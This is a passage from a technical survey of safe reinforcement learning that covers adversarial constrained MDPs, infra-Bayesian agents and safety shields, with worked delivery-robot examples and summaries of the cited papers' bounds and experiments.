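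Researchers disagree about whether this is a fair comparison. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, consider it the right one when limits are strict, because a policy that is safe on average may be unsafe in a particular episode. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, call it "rather restrictive".

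If the delivery robot falls on 2% of its trips past the stairs and the limit is 5%, it can take the short route every time and earn 10 per trip. If the owner lowers the limit to 1% on one day out of 1,000, a fixed policy that is safe every day can take the short route on only half of its trips, so it earns 8 per trip on all 1,000 days. One strict day lowers the standard by a fifth, and a learner can have no regret while earning much less than it safely could. This is still the better standard for a stairwell, because a more lenient rule later does not undo an earlier fall.

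With this comparison, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, OMDPD, achieves regret and positive violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It penalises costs with a weight, much like the algorithms that maximise reward minus λ times cost. Those algorithms lower the weight after safe episodes, whereas OMDPD keeps a running total of positive violations and increases the weight exponentially as the total grows. It needs full feedback about the costs, but it doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance.

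OMDPD also works without strict feasibility (Slater's condition), the assumption that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. This assumption fails, for example, if falls are allowed on at most 5% of trips and even the safest route through the building causes them on exactly 5%. Many earlier bounds are inversely proportional to the margin, so they become useless as it shrinks.

Algorithms that keep separate estimates for every state are impractical in very large environments. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features, such as the robot's speed or its distance from the stairs. The best earlier algorithm for this class had bounds of order T^(3/4), even though it allowed only rewards to be adversarial. It blended random behaviour into each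 policy to keep the penalty weight stable, but this made the set of possible policies so complicated that the learner's estimates became less precise. Yu and colleagues stabilise the weight by adding a term to its update, so they need no blending. Their bounds on regret and positive violation are of order √T, even with adversarial costs and without assuming strict feasibility. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. The new algorithm requires full feedback.

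A bound of order √T still permits a good deal of harm. Over 10,000 episodes, it allows a total violation of about 100 times some constant, and most of that violation could occur at the start.

### Settling for a fraction of the reward

A learner can still compete with the policy that is safe on average if it accepts only part of that policy's reward. Let ρ be the largest margin by which any single policy satisfies the constraint in every episode. Suppose that an episode has H steps and that each step costs between −1 and 1. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin. With probability ρ/(ρ + H), follow π\*, and otherwise follow the policy with the largest margin. An episode under π\* costs at most H, and an episode under the safest policy costs at most −ρ, so the expected cost is at most

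H × ρ/(ρ + H) − ρ × H/(ρ + H) = 0.

This mixture stays within the limit in every episode, whatever the adversary does, and earns at least a fraction ρ/(ρ + H) of the reward of π\* if rewards are never negative. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) use the single-round version of this argument to explain why such guarantees are possible in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. The learner doesn't know π\* in advance, but it can compete with the mixture because the mixture is safe in every episode.

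In the example with actions A and B, ρ is zero because B has no margin, so the guaranteed fraction is also zero. If B's cost were −0.25, ρ would be 0.25 and the fraction would be one fifth. The learner could then play A in a fifth of the rounds even when A's cost is +1, because the average cost would be 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

Germano and colleagues gave the first algorithm of this kind for constrained MDPs, using full feedback. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, achieved it with bandit feedback. "Best of both worlds" means that one algorithm handles two kinds of environment without being told which it faces:

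- If the costs come at random from a fixed distribution, regret and net violation are both of order √T.
- If an adversary chooses the costs, net violation is still of order √T, and the learner earns a share of the optimal reward of order ρ/(ρ + H).

The algorithm consists of two learners, one for the policy and one for the weight λ on costs. Earlier methods had to know ρ to cap λ. Stradi and colleagues avoid this by requiring both learners to have low regret over every run of consecutive episodes, not just over all episodes together. If λ stays high for a while, the policy learner must do nearly as well during that time as the safest policy, whose margin would bring λ down again.

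The guarantee has three weaknesses. First, it covers only net violation, so safe episodes can offset dangerous ones. Second, the fraction is small when episodes are long. It is about 5% with 100 steps and a margin of 5, and it never exceeds one half because the margin ρ is at most the episode length H. Third, with a single constraint, the theorem applies only if the number of episodes T is at least 112⁴ × (H/ρ)⁸. That is about 157 million episodes for the largest possible margin, and 100 million times as many for a margin a tenth that size.

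*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on T. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, estimates the cost of each action in each state and considers only policies that appear to satisfy the constraint, without using λ. While the total violation is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm weights all past observations equally in its estimate. Once the total exceeds that level, it gives recent observations more weight so that it can adapt to an adversary who has changed the costs.

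With random costs, WC-OPS has regret and positive violation of order √T, even if no policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. With adversarial costs, its net violation is of order √T whether or not such a policy exists. If one does, the learner's reward also approaches a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward any policy could earn without constraints. Here ρ is the per-step margin that the safest policy keeps in every state it visits, which is stricter than keeping it on average over an episode. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) targets the same fraction for resource allocation under adversarial constraints, and its learner isn't told ρ either.

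The constants are still so large that, in an environment with 50 states, four actions and one constraint, the bound on violation is higher than the worst total any learner could produce until about four billion episodes have passed. WC-OPS did much better than this bound in small simulations with random rewards and costs. Its regret was similar to that of an algorithm designed for random costs, and its violation was considerably lower.

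### Limiting how much the rule can change

An adversary who can rewrite the rule completely in every episode is an extreme case. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure how far the adversary actually departs from a fixed rule. For the costs, this "corruption" is

C = min over g of Σ ‖E[g_t] − g‖₁,

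where g_t lists the costs of all actions in all states in episode t, and g is a fixed list chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The same definition applies to rewards, and the larger of the two numbers counts.

If an adversary adds 1 to the cost of one action in 50 of 10,000 episodes and changes nothing else, C is 50. In the example with actions A and B, C is zero if the rule stays strict. If the rule relaxes, the cost of A is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so C equals T for any choice of fixed comparison cost.

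Stradi and colleagues prove bounds of order √T + C on both regret and positive violation under bandit feedback, with regret measured against the policy that is safe on average. For C = 50 and T = 10,000, each bound is about 150, ignoring constants. When C is as large as T, the bounds become trivial, so they do not contradict the impossibility result.

An adversary whose changes add up to at most C can shift the average of N observations by at most C/N. If the learner knows C, it widens the margin of error around each estimate by this amount, plus a small correction, and then chooses the most rewarding policy that might still be safe. If it doesn't know C, it runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow.

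This measure also counts changes in the rewards as corruption. If rewards vary freely while the safety rule stays the same, C may be close to T, which makes the bounds useless even though learning is still possible. In their 2026 paper on constrained bandits, which are problems with a single state, Stradi and colleagues count only changes to the constraints. With full feedback, regret and positive violation are again of order √T + C, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

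With bandit feedback, positive violation is still of order √T + C, but the bound on regret rises to √T + C√T. The algorithm begins with about √T rounds of uniform exploration. An adversary who can choose when to interfere would do so in these rounds, because using the whole budget there can shift the learner's estimates by about C/√T, and an error of that size over T rounds adds up to C√T. For C = 50 and T = 10,000, C√T is 5,000, half of the largest possible loss.

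### Changing rewards under a fixed rule

Suppose now that the adversary can change only the rewards, while the safety costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution. The robot's customers might alter their delivery preferences every day, for example, while the stairs stay equally slippery. Stradi and colleagues show in their paper on hard constraints that the learner can then keep three different kinds of promise, depending on what it knows:

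- If some policy satisfies the constraint, even with no margin, both regret and positive violation can be sublinear.
- If some policy satisfies it with a margin but the learner doesn't know which, positive violation can stay below a constant however long learning lasts.
- If the learner knows such a policy and its expected cost, it can satisfy the constraint in every episode with high probability, while its regret is still sublinear.

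A learner can guarantee zero violations only if it knows a safe policy in advance, because it has no information in its first episode and any untested action might exceed the limit. Stradi and colleagues note that engineers often have such a policy, such as doing nothing.

Their algorithm for the zero-violation case, S-OPS, mixes the known policy with a more rewarding candidate. Let α be the limit, β the cost of the known policy and w a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. If w is above α, the learner follows the known policy with probability

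(w − α)/(w − β)

and the candidate otherwise. For the delivery robot, α is 0.05 and the long route has β = 0. If the robot knows only that the short route causes falls on at most 20% of trips, the formula gives 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. The robot therefore takes the short route on a quarter of its trips, exactly the plan it followed when it first explored safely. As the pessimistic estimate falls to 0.1, the share rises to a half, and at 0.05 the robot no longer needs the long route.

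"Zero violation" refers to expected cost, so the robot may still fall on one trip in twenty.

### The price of exploring from a safe start

A cautious learner can explore only as much as its margin allows. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, determined how much reward this costs. They distinguish two margins. The initial margin d is the amount by which the known starting policy is sure to be under the limit. (It has nothing to do with the threshold d of a constrained MDP.) The margin ρ is the largest that any policy in the environment could achieve, and the learner does not know it. Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm with zero violation must, in some environments, have regret of at least the order of

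√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

Their algorithm, MA-OPS, matches this up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose the owner can certify only that the robot's usual route causes falls on at most 4.9% of trips, against a limit of 5%, so d is 0.001. Some other route causes none, so ρ is 0.05, but the robot doesn't know which route that is. Over a million trips, each term of the bound is about 20,000, ignoring constants. S-OPS relies on the starting policy throughout. Zuo and Stradi improved its bound to √T/d, but here that equals a million, the most the robot could lose.

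The term 1/(dρ) comes from starting with a policy whose safety margin d is small. In the proof, two attractive actions look alike, but only one has the large margin ρ. The learner must be safe whichever one that is, so it can try them with a probability of only about d/ρ, or 2% for the robot. Each attempt yields information on the order of ρ², so each episode yields about dρ on average, and the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the two actions apart. Until then, it loses a fixed amount of reward in nearly every episode. If the robot's starting route had the full margin of 0.05, this phase would take about 400 trips instead of 20,000.

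The term √T/ρ comes instead from uncertainty about costs. If a rewarding action's cost is either exactly at the limit or above it by about 1/√T, T episodes are not enough to tell which, so a safe learner has to assume the higher cost. To compensate, it must choose less rewarding actions with a probability of about 1/(ρ√T), which adds up to a loss of about √T/ρ over T episodes. Stradi and colleagues had already proved that this loss applies to every algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T, so tolerating small violations would not avoid it.

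MA-OPS reaches the lower bound by first searching for a better starting policy. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin and tests the policy that seems to achieve it, mixing in the known policy often enough to stay within the limit. The search ends when a pessimistic estimate of the tested policy's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new policy as its safe option. The reward lost to a bad starting policy is therefore fixed, however long the robot keeps learning.

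The guarantee of zero violation holds from the first episode, but only while the limit stays fixed. If the owner lowers the limit from 5% to 4.8% during the search, a starting route with a fall rate of 4.9% exceeds it, and the robot has no safe policy left to mix in.

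## Treating the unmodelled part of the world as an opponent

An adversary in an online constrained MDP can change the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. When a robot works in a real building, the transition probabilities change too, because people move furniture, crowd the corridors and learn the robot's habits. No list of hypotheses that fits in the robot's memory will include an exact description of all this.

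Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a theory for agents in this position. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes only part of the environment, and the agent assumes that an opponent chooses the rest. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy presented the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy also devised delegative reinforcement learning.

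### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian agent's predictions eventually match what it observes if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how this can fail when the truth is missing. Suppose an agent believes that it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The flips actually come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data the agent has collected, at the end of each run it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just seen, but the next run, twice as long, contains only the other one.

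An opponent can exploit such a gap. In another of Gelb's examples, an agent bets on the answer to one of two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. If it assumes that the choice of question doesn't depend on its answers, it expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But an opponent chooses the question, and can predict both the correct answers and the agent's bets. The agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the opponent asks one that the agent gets wrong, so the agent loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet.

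A longer list doesn't remove the problem. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent whose hypotheses all treat observations as independent random draws. The agent takes a bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and the right action from then on. Under every hypothesis on the list, the pattern soon breaks, so the agent wastes only about two steps on average and counts as an excellent learner. In a world where the observations really do alternate forever, it always takes the bad action. Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, but it rules out any general theorem that an agent that learns well under the hypotheses on its list will also learn well in a world outside the list.

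### Choosing for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each action a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. One such hypothesis is that the delivery robot falls on the short route with a probability q between 0.01 and 0.1. The hypothesis doesn't make any value of q more likely than another, and it allows q to change from trip to trip.

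The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward over the credal set, and takes the action for which this is highest. This is the maximin rule:

choose a to maximise min over P in K(a) of E_P[r],

where K(a) is the credal set for action a and r is the reward.

Suppose now that each fall subtracts a repair cost of 60 from the robot's reward. The short route then earns 10 − 60q on average, which is 9.4 if q = 0.01 and 4 if q = 0.1. The long route always earns 6, so the maximin rule picks the long route. A Bayesian robot that considers every q in the interval equally likely uses the average, 0.055, so it expects the short route to earn 6.7 and takes it.

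In a robust MDP, the agent knows the set of possibilities from the start, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has several hypotheses and must learn which of them hold. Suppose the robot also considers a narrower hypothesis, that q is between 0.01 and 0.05. If that is true, the short route earns at least 7, so the robot has to try it. But the opponent may keep q low at first to lure the robot onto that route.

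Matolcsi shows that a simple rule is enough here. The robot takes the route with the better average so far and tries the other at ever longer intervals. If the narrow hypothesis is true, the short route's average can't stay below 7 in the long run. If only the wide one is true, the robot leaves the short route once that route's average drops below 6. Either way, the robot's overall average ends up at least as high as the true hypothesis guarantees.

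### How fast such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, work out how quickly regret can fall in this kind of problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. Nature chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and may take everything that has happened so far into account.
3. The agent sees an outcome from this distribution and calculates its reward, between 0 and 1, from the action and the outcome.

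Regret over T rounds is T × V minus the agent's expected total reward, where V is the most that an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis. This standard is lenient. If q is 0.01 every day, the short route earns 9.4, but under the wide hypothesis the robot only has to match 6. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because earlier work by Tian and colleagues had found robust MDPs where regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the bound holds for each of them, so the standard rises when a more favourable hypothesis is also true. If q never exceeds 0.05, for example, the robot has to match 7.

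The bound depends on three quantities. The first, the "fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient", measures the conflict between earning reward and learning about the environment. At any time, some hypotheses roughly agree with the agent's predictions about the actions it is likely to take, so the agent cannot learn which of them is true from the outcomes of those actions. The coefficient, dec_ε, is roughly the most that the agent can lose per round under such a hypothesis if it chooses its actions as well as possible. ε sets how close the agreement must be, and hypotheses slightly further away count for less.

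The other two quantities describe the predictions. The inaccuracy β is the total distance by which they fall outside the credal sets of a true hypothesis. The optimism α is the total amount by which predicted rewards exceed real ones. Appel and Kosoy prove that

regret ≤ 2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where δ is the probability that the limits on α and β fail.

Accurate predictions can be very optimistic with credal sets, but not with ordinary probabilities. For example, a prediction of 0.9 is compatible with the hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7, even if the real reward is always 0.8.

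To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy generate the predictions with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who gains money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside its credal sets. An extra bettor, the pessimist, gains money if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can hold more than this total, neither error can grow without limit. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, β is at most about 15 and α at most about 540.

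If dec_ε shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^p for any p < 1. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds don't match.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two settings. One is the robust linear bandit, a single-state problem in which linear equations define the credal sets. Kosoy (2024) had already proved a √T bound for this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and the new bound grows more slowly with the number of unknown parameters. The other is a robust MDP that restarts after each episode. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), if rewards are scaled so that the total reward per episode is at most about 1.

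For 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, this bound exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tian and colleagues' earlier bound grows faster, like T^(2/3), but by the same calculation it is smaller for the first 40 million episodes.

### The cost of computing the answer

These bounds are stated in rounds of experience and don't limit computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust MDPs is not computationally efficient, and nobody has yet found an efficient one with √T regret. An efficient algorithm exists for the case where the agent can see its opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent stands for everything the agent can't model.

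*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for one version of the linear problem, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball. The learner starts with an optimistic model in which nature can do very little, and repeats the action with the best worst case under that model. When the average outcome strays too far from what the model allows, the learner enlarges the model to include what nature has just done. This can happen only about log T times, and regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

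Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all lists of probabilities that add up to one. Then even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best action efficiently. An agent with only a few actions avoids this difficulty, because it can treat each one as a separate slot machine. But in an episodic MDP each "action" is a whole policy, and there are about 10⁶⁰ policies with just 10 states, four actions and 10 steps.

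### Experiments with two arms

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on problems whose state doesn't change, most of them with two slot-machine arms. When they gave it a single precise belief instead of a set of beliefs, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

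In one experiment, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 below that of the best arm at any step, while an agent that always takes the first arm can fall 0.5 below. Each classical agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

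They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment has one arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that does so with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with either a 99% or a 1% probability of being in one. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for the actual world.

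| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its probability) did about as badly with the wrong prior, having catastrophes in 64.5% of runs. With the right prior in the mostly risky worlds, they had catastrophes in 7.5% of runs and a median regret of 28.8. Both figures were worse than the infra-Bayesian agent's, but their 95th-percentile regret was slightly lower, at 124.8.

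The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action they currently rate best. The infra-Bayesian agent beat only one of them, the one whose prior was badly wrong. The figures imply runs of about 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward will avoid that arm once it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. The true world was always among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. A catastrophe was only a very large negative reward, and the agent carried on after it.

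### Too much caution and too little safety

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent took the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Critics of maximin call the rule too cautious because of this sort of behaviour. The theory addresses this by requiring the agent to be pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open. An agent with a separate hypothesis for safe worlds could learn to use the better arm, but it would have to pull that arm many times, and in a risky world those pulls cause the catastrophe.

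Low regret can also coexist with a great deal of harm. Suppose the robot that follows the route with the best average so far no longer explores occasionally, and repairs cost 60 per fall. The opponent keeps q at 0.01 for 1,000 trips on the short route, then raises it to 0.1. The robot's average is 9.4 before the change and takes another 1,700 trips to drop to 6. By then the robot has fallen about 180 times, on 6.7% of its trips against a limit of 5%, and its regret under the wide hypothesis is zero. If each fall cost 80, the overall rate would be exactly 5% when the robot switched routes, but it would still have made 800 trips at twice the limit. A robot that tested its hypotheses would notice the change sooner, but the regret bound doesn't require this.

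Matolcsi describes a similar problem with unexplained good luck. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it assumes the worst about everything else. Then it finds a coin in its pocket that is worth more to it than avoiding a burn. No hypothesis on its list explains why an opponent would allow this, so a low-regret policy may then do anything, including touching the stove. Hypotheses that account for most good events would prevent the mistake, but nobody knows how detailed they would have to be. One proposed hypothesis is that everything else causes at most a certain loss on average. Matolcsi objects that a long enough run of bad luck can refute this for any fixed averaging period, and that an average over the agent's whole life takes too long to test.

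The theory doesn't solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is a special case in which every credal set has one member, so the theory doesn't help the robot in front of two doors, one of which hides a lift shaft. Appel and Kosoy's MDPs restart after every episode. A more general theorem that Matolcsi attributes to Kosoy needs no restarts, but it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the opponent does. Delegative reinforcement learning handles traps by using an adviser, which none of these theorems includes.

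Appel, Kosoy and Pathak have proved that, in bandits and small episodic MDPs, an agent can learn to obtain the reward that a partial description of the world guarantees. The result assumes that the opponent stays within that description and that the agent's observations are genuine. Since the agent calculates its reward from what it observes, an attacker who makes falls look like clean deliveries also raises the reward used in the theorem.

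In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy says the theory should eventually make it possible to prove that methods for aligning AI work under clearly stated assumptions. This broader aim is still a research goal, and reaching it would require hypotheses simple enough to compute with and detailed enough to describe the real world usefully.

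## Shields computed from an incomplete model

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents count only reward, so a robot can meet them and still fall far too often. A shield can enforce the safety limit directly by removing unsafe actions, and the agent can use any learning method to choose among the rest. Engineers compute the shield from a discrete model of the environment. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, so it is often far simpler than the environment. However, the shield protects the agent only to the extent that the model is correct.

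### A game against everything the model allows

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields from earlier work on enforcing rules in running software. Their example is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

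The shield needs two inputs:

- A safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) forbids an overflow, and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.
- An abstraction, which is a finite model of everything the environment might do. It contains no probabilities. For the tank, it consists of the possible water levels and the ranges of the two flows.

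An algorithm turns the abstraction and the safety rule into a game. At each step, the environment can do anything the abstraction allows and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm finds every situation from which the controller can keep from ever losing, and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another of these situations. For example, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close again.

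The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent obeys the rule from the first step of learning. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far.

Both proofs assume that the abstraction is correct. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. Three seconds later the total reaches 102 litres, and the 100-litre tank overflows. The algorithm counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

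A shield can protect against any strategy an opponent uses, as long as the opponent's moves are within the abstraction. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a second agent. The shield permitted only moves with zero risk of capture, even if the pursuer always made the worst possible move for the agent. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, while an unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

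The pursuer in this environment follows a fixed patrol route, so the guarantee covers a much stronger opponent than the one in the experiment. However, the shield used the exact rules of the grid, which the software translated automatically from the environment. The software also has to list every state, which limits it to small environments.

### Tolerating some risk

A strict shield is of little use on a slippery floor, because it blocks the short route whenever the delivery robot's probability q of falling there is above zero. A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability that the agent breaks the rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

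Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a path beside lava, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent fell into the lava only a few times during training. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

A risk threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. If a shield allows an action with a 1% risk of an accident, an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

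Calculating the risk of every action in every state beforehand is also impractical in large environments. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate it while the agent is running. For example, a robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until the next junction, so the shield uses this time to calculate the risk of each option over the next k steps, accounting for every move that other agents might make. The shield may not finish in time, so the robot has to be able to wait. It also ignores dangers more than k steps away.

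Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and concluded that agents should keep their shields after training. In most experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. This happened even when the shield gave the agent a negative reward for every action it blocked.

### Updating the model during operation

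Online shields still need a model of how the environment works. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) estimate the model's probabilities from observations in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, where a shield can overrule a set of traffic lights. The program counts how often each action leads to each next state. Before it adds a new observation, it multiplies the old counts by a factor λ below 1, so older observations gradually count for less. It recomputes the shield every 500 seconds. In a simulation where traffic at a crossing shifted until 65% of the cars were on one road, the adaptive shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with lights on a fixed schedule. However, the shields minimise an average cost and do not enforce a safety limit.

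Forgetting also limits how much evidence a shield can accumulate. Past observations together never count for more than 1/(1 − λ) new ones, which is ten for λ = 0.9 and fewer than two for λ = 0.3, the value Pranger and colleagues used. Ten trips without a fall are weak evidence that q is below 5%, since they would happen 11% of the time even if q were 20%. A robot that forgets quickly enough to notice fresh wax therefore never has enough evidence to be confident that the floor is dry.

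In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the environment varies in a few hidden parameters, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Their method handles continuous states, as safety filters for drones do. The robot predicts its next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand, and keeps adjusting the weights to fit its latest movements. It then adds a margin based on the errors of its earlier predictions, a technique called conformal prediction. With a permitted failure rate δ of 2%, the margin is wide enough to have covered about 98% of those errors. The shield predicts the result of several candidate actions and picks one that would be safe even if the prediction were off by this margin. If there is none, it picks the least dangerous action.

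Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε is zero if a safe action is always available. With δ = 0.02, even the best case permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε is 0.1, the bound permits 118.

The tests used simulated robots and combined the shield with a training objective that favours safe actions. Gravity and other parameters lay outside the training range, and there were more obstacles than in training. The robots earned good rewards with few violations, even though they had to infer the hidden parameters and the competing algorithms were given the true values. The method needs a large set of recordings, here a million simulated steps, and nobody has yet tried it on a physical robot. The margin also depends on past errors, so an attacker who suddenly changes the friction can cause an accident before the margin widens.

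### From samples to a robust model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a stronger guarantee for environments whose probabilities are unknown but fixed. They replace each estimated probability by an interval and compute a shield that works for every value in it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator, and record the next state each time.
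2. Calculate an interval for the probability of each transition.
3. Combine the intervals into a robust MDP, in which an adversary may choose any probabilities within them.
4. Calculate the lowest probability of breaking the safety rule that the agent can guarantee from each state against this adversary.
5. Give the agent a violation budget, equal at the start to the highest probability of a violation that the designers will accept.
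6. Train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, but permit only choices that stay within the budget.

For the second step they use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which statisticians also use for opinion polls and clinical trials. The interval contains every probability for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. If the robot has made N trips past the stairs without a fall, the interval for q runs from 0 to

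1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. With τ = 0.05, the upper end is about 7.1% after 50 trips and about 1.8% after 200. A shield that either permits or blocks the short route therefore keeps it closed after 50 clean trips if the limit is 5%, and opens it after 200. The route opens at 72 trips. The earlier figure of 59 came from a test that used the whole 5% error on the upper end, whereas this interval reserves half of it for the lower end.

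A shield depends on many intervals, and all of them have to be right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among all the transitions. A grid with 225 squares and five actions has up to 225² × 5, or about 253,000, possible transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, the robot needs 315 clean trips, compared with 72 for a single interval. The increase is modest because the number of trips grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

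The interval never shrinks to zero, however many clean trips the robot makes, so data alone cannot show that a fall is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose two solutions. The designers can specify in advance which transitions exist, or they can set a minimum probability for every transition. Suppose they set this minimum at 2%. For the short route alone, 183 clean trips are then enough to conclude that nobody falls there. If q is actually 1%, the minimum is wrong, and the shield treats a dangerous route as having no risk.

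### Spending a violation budget

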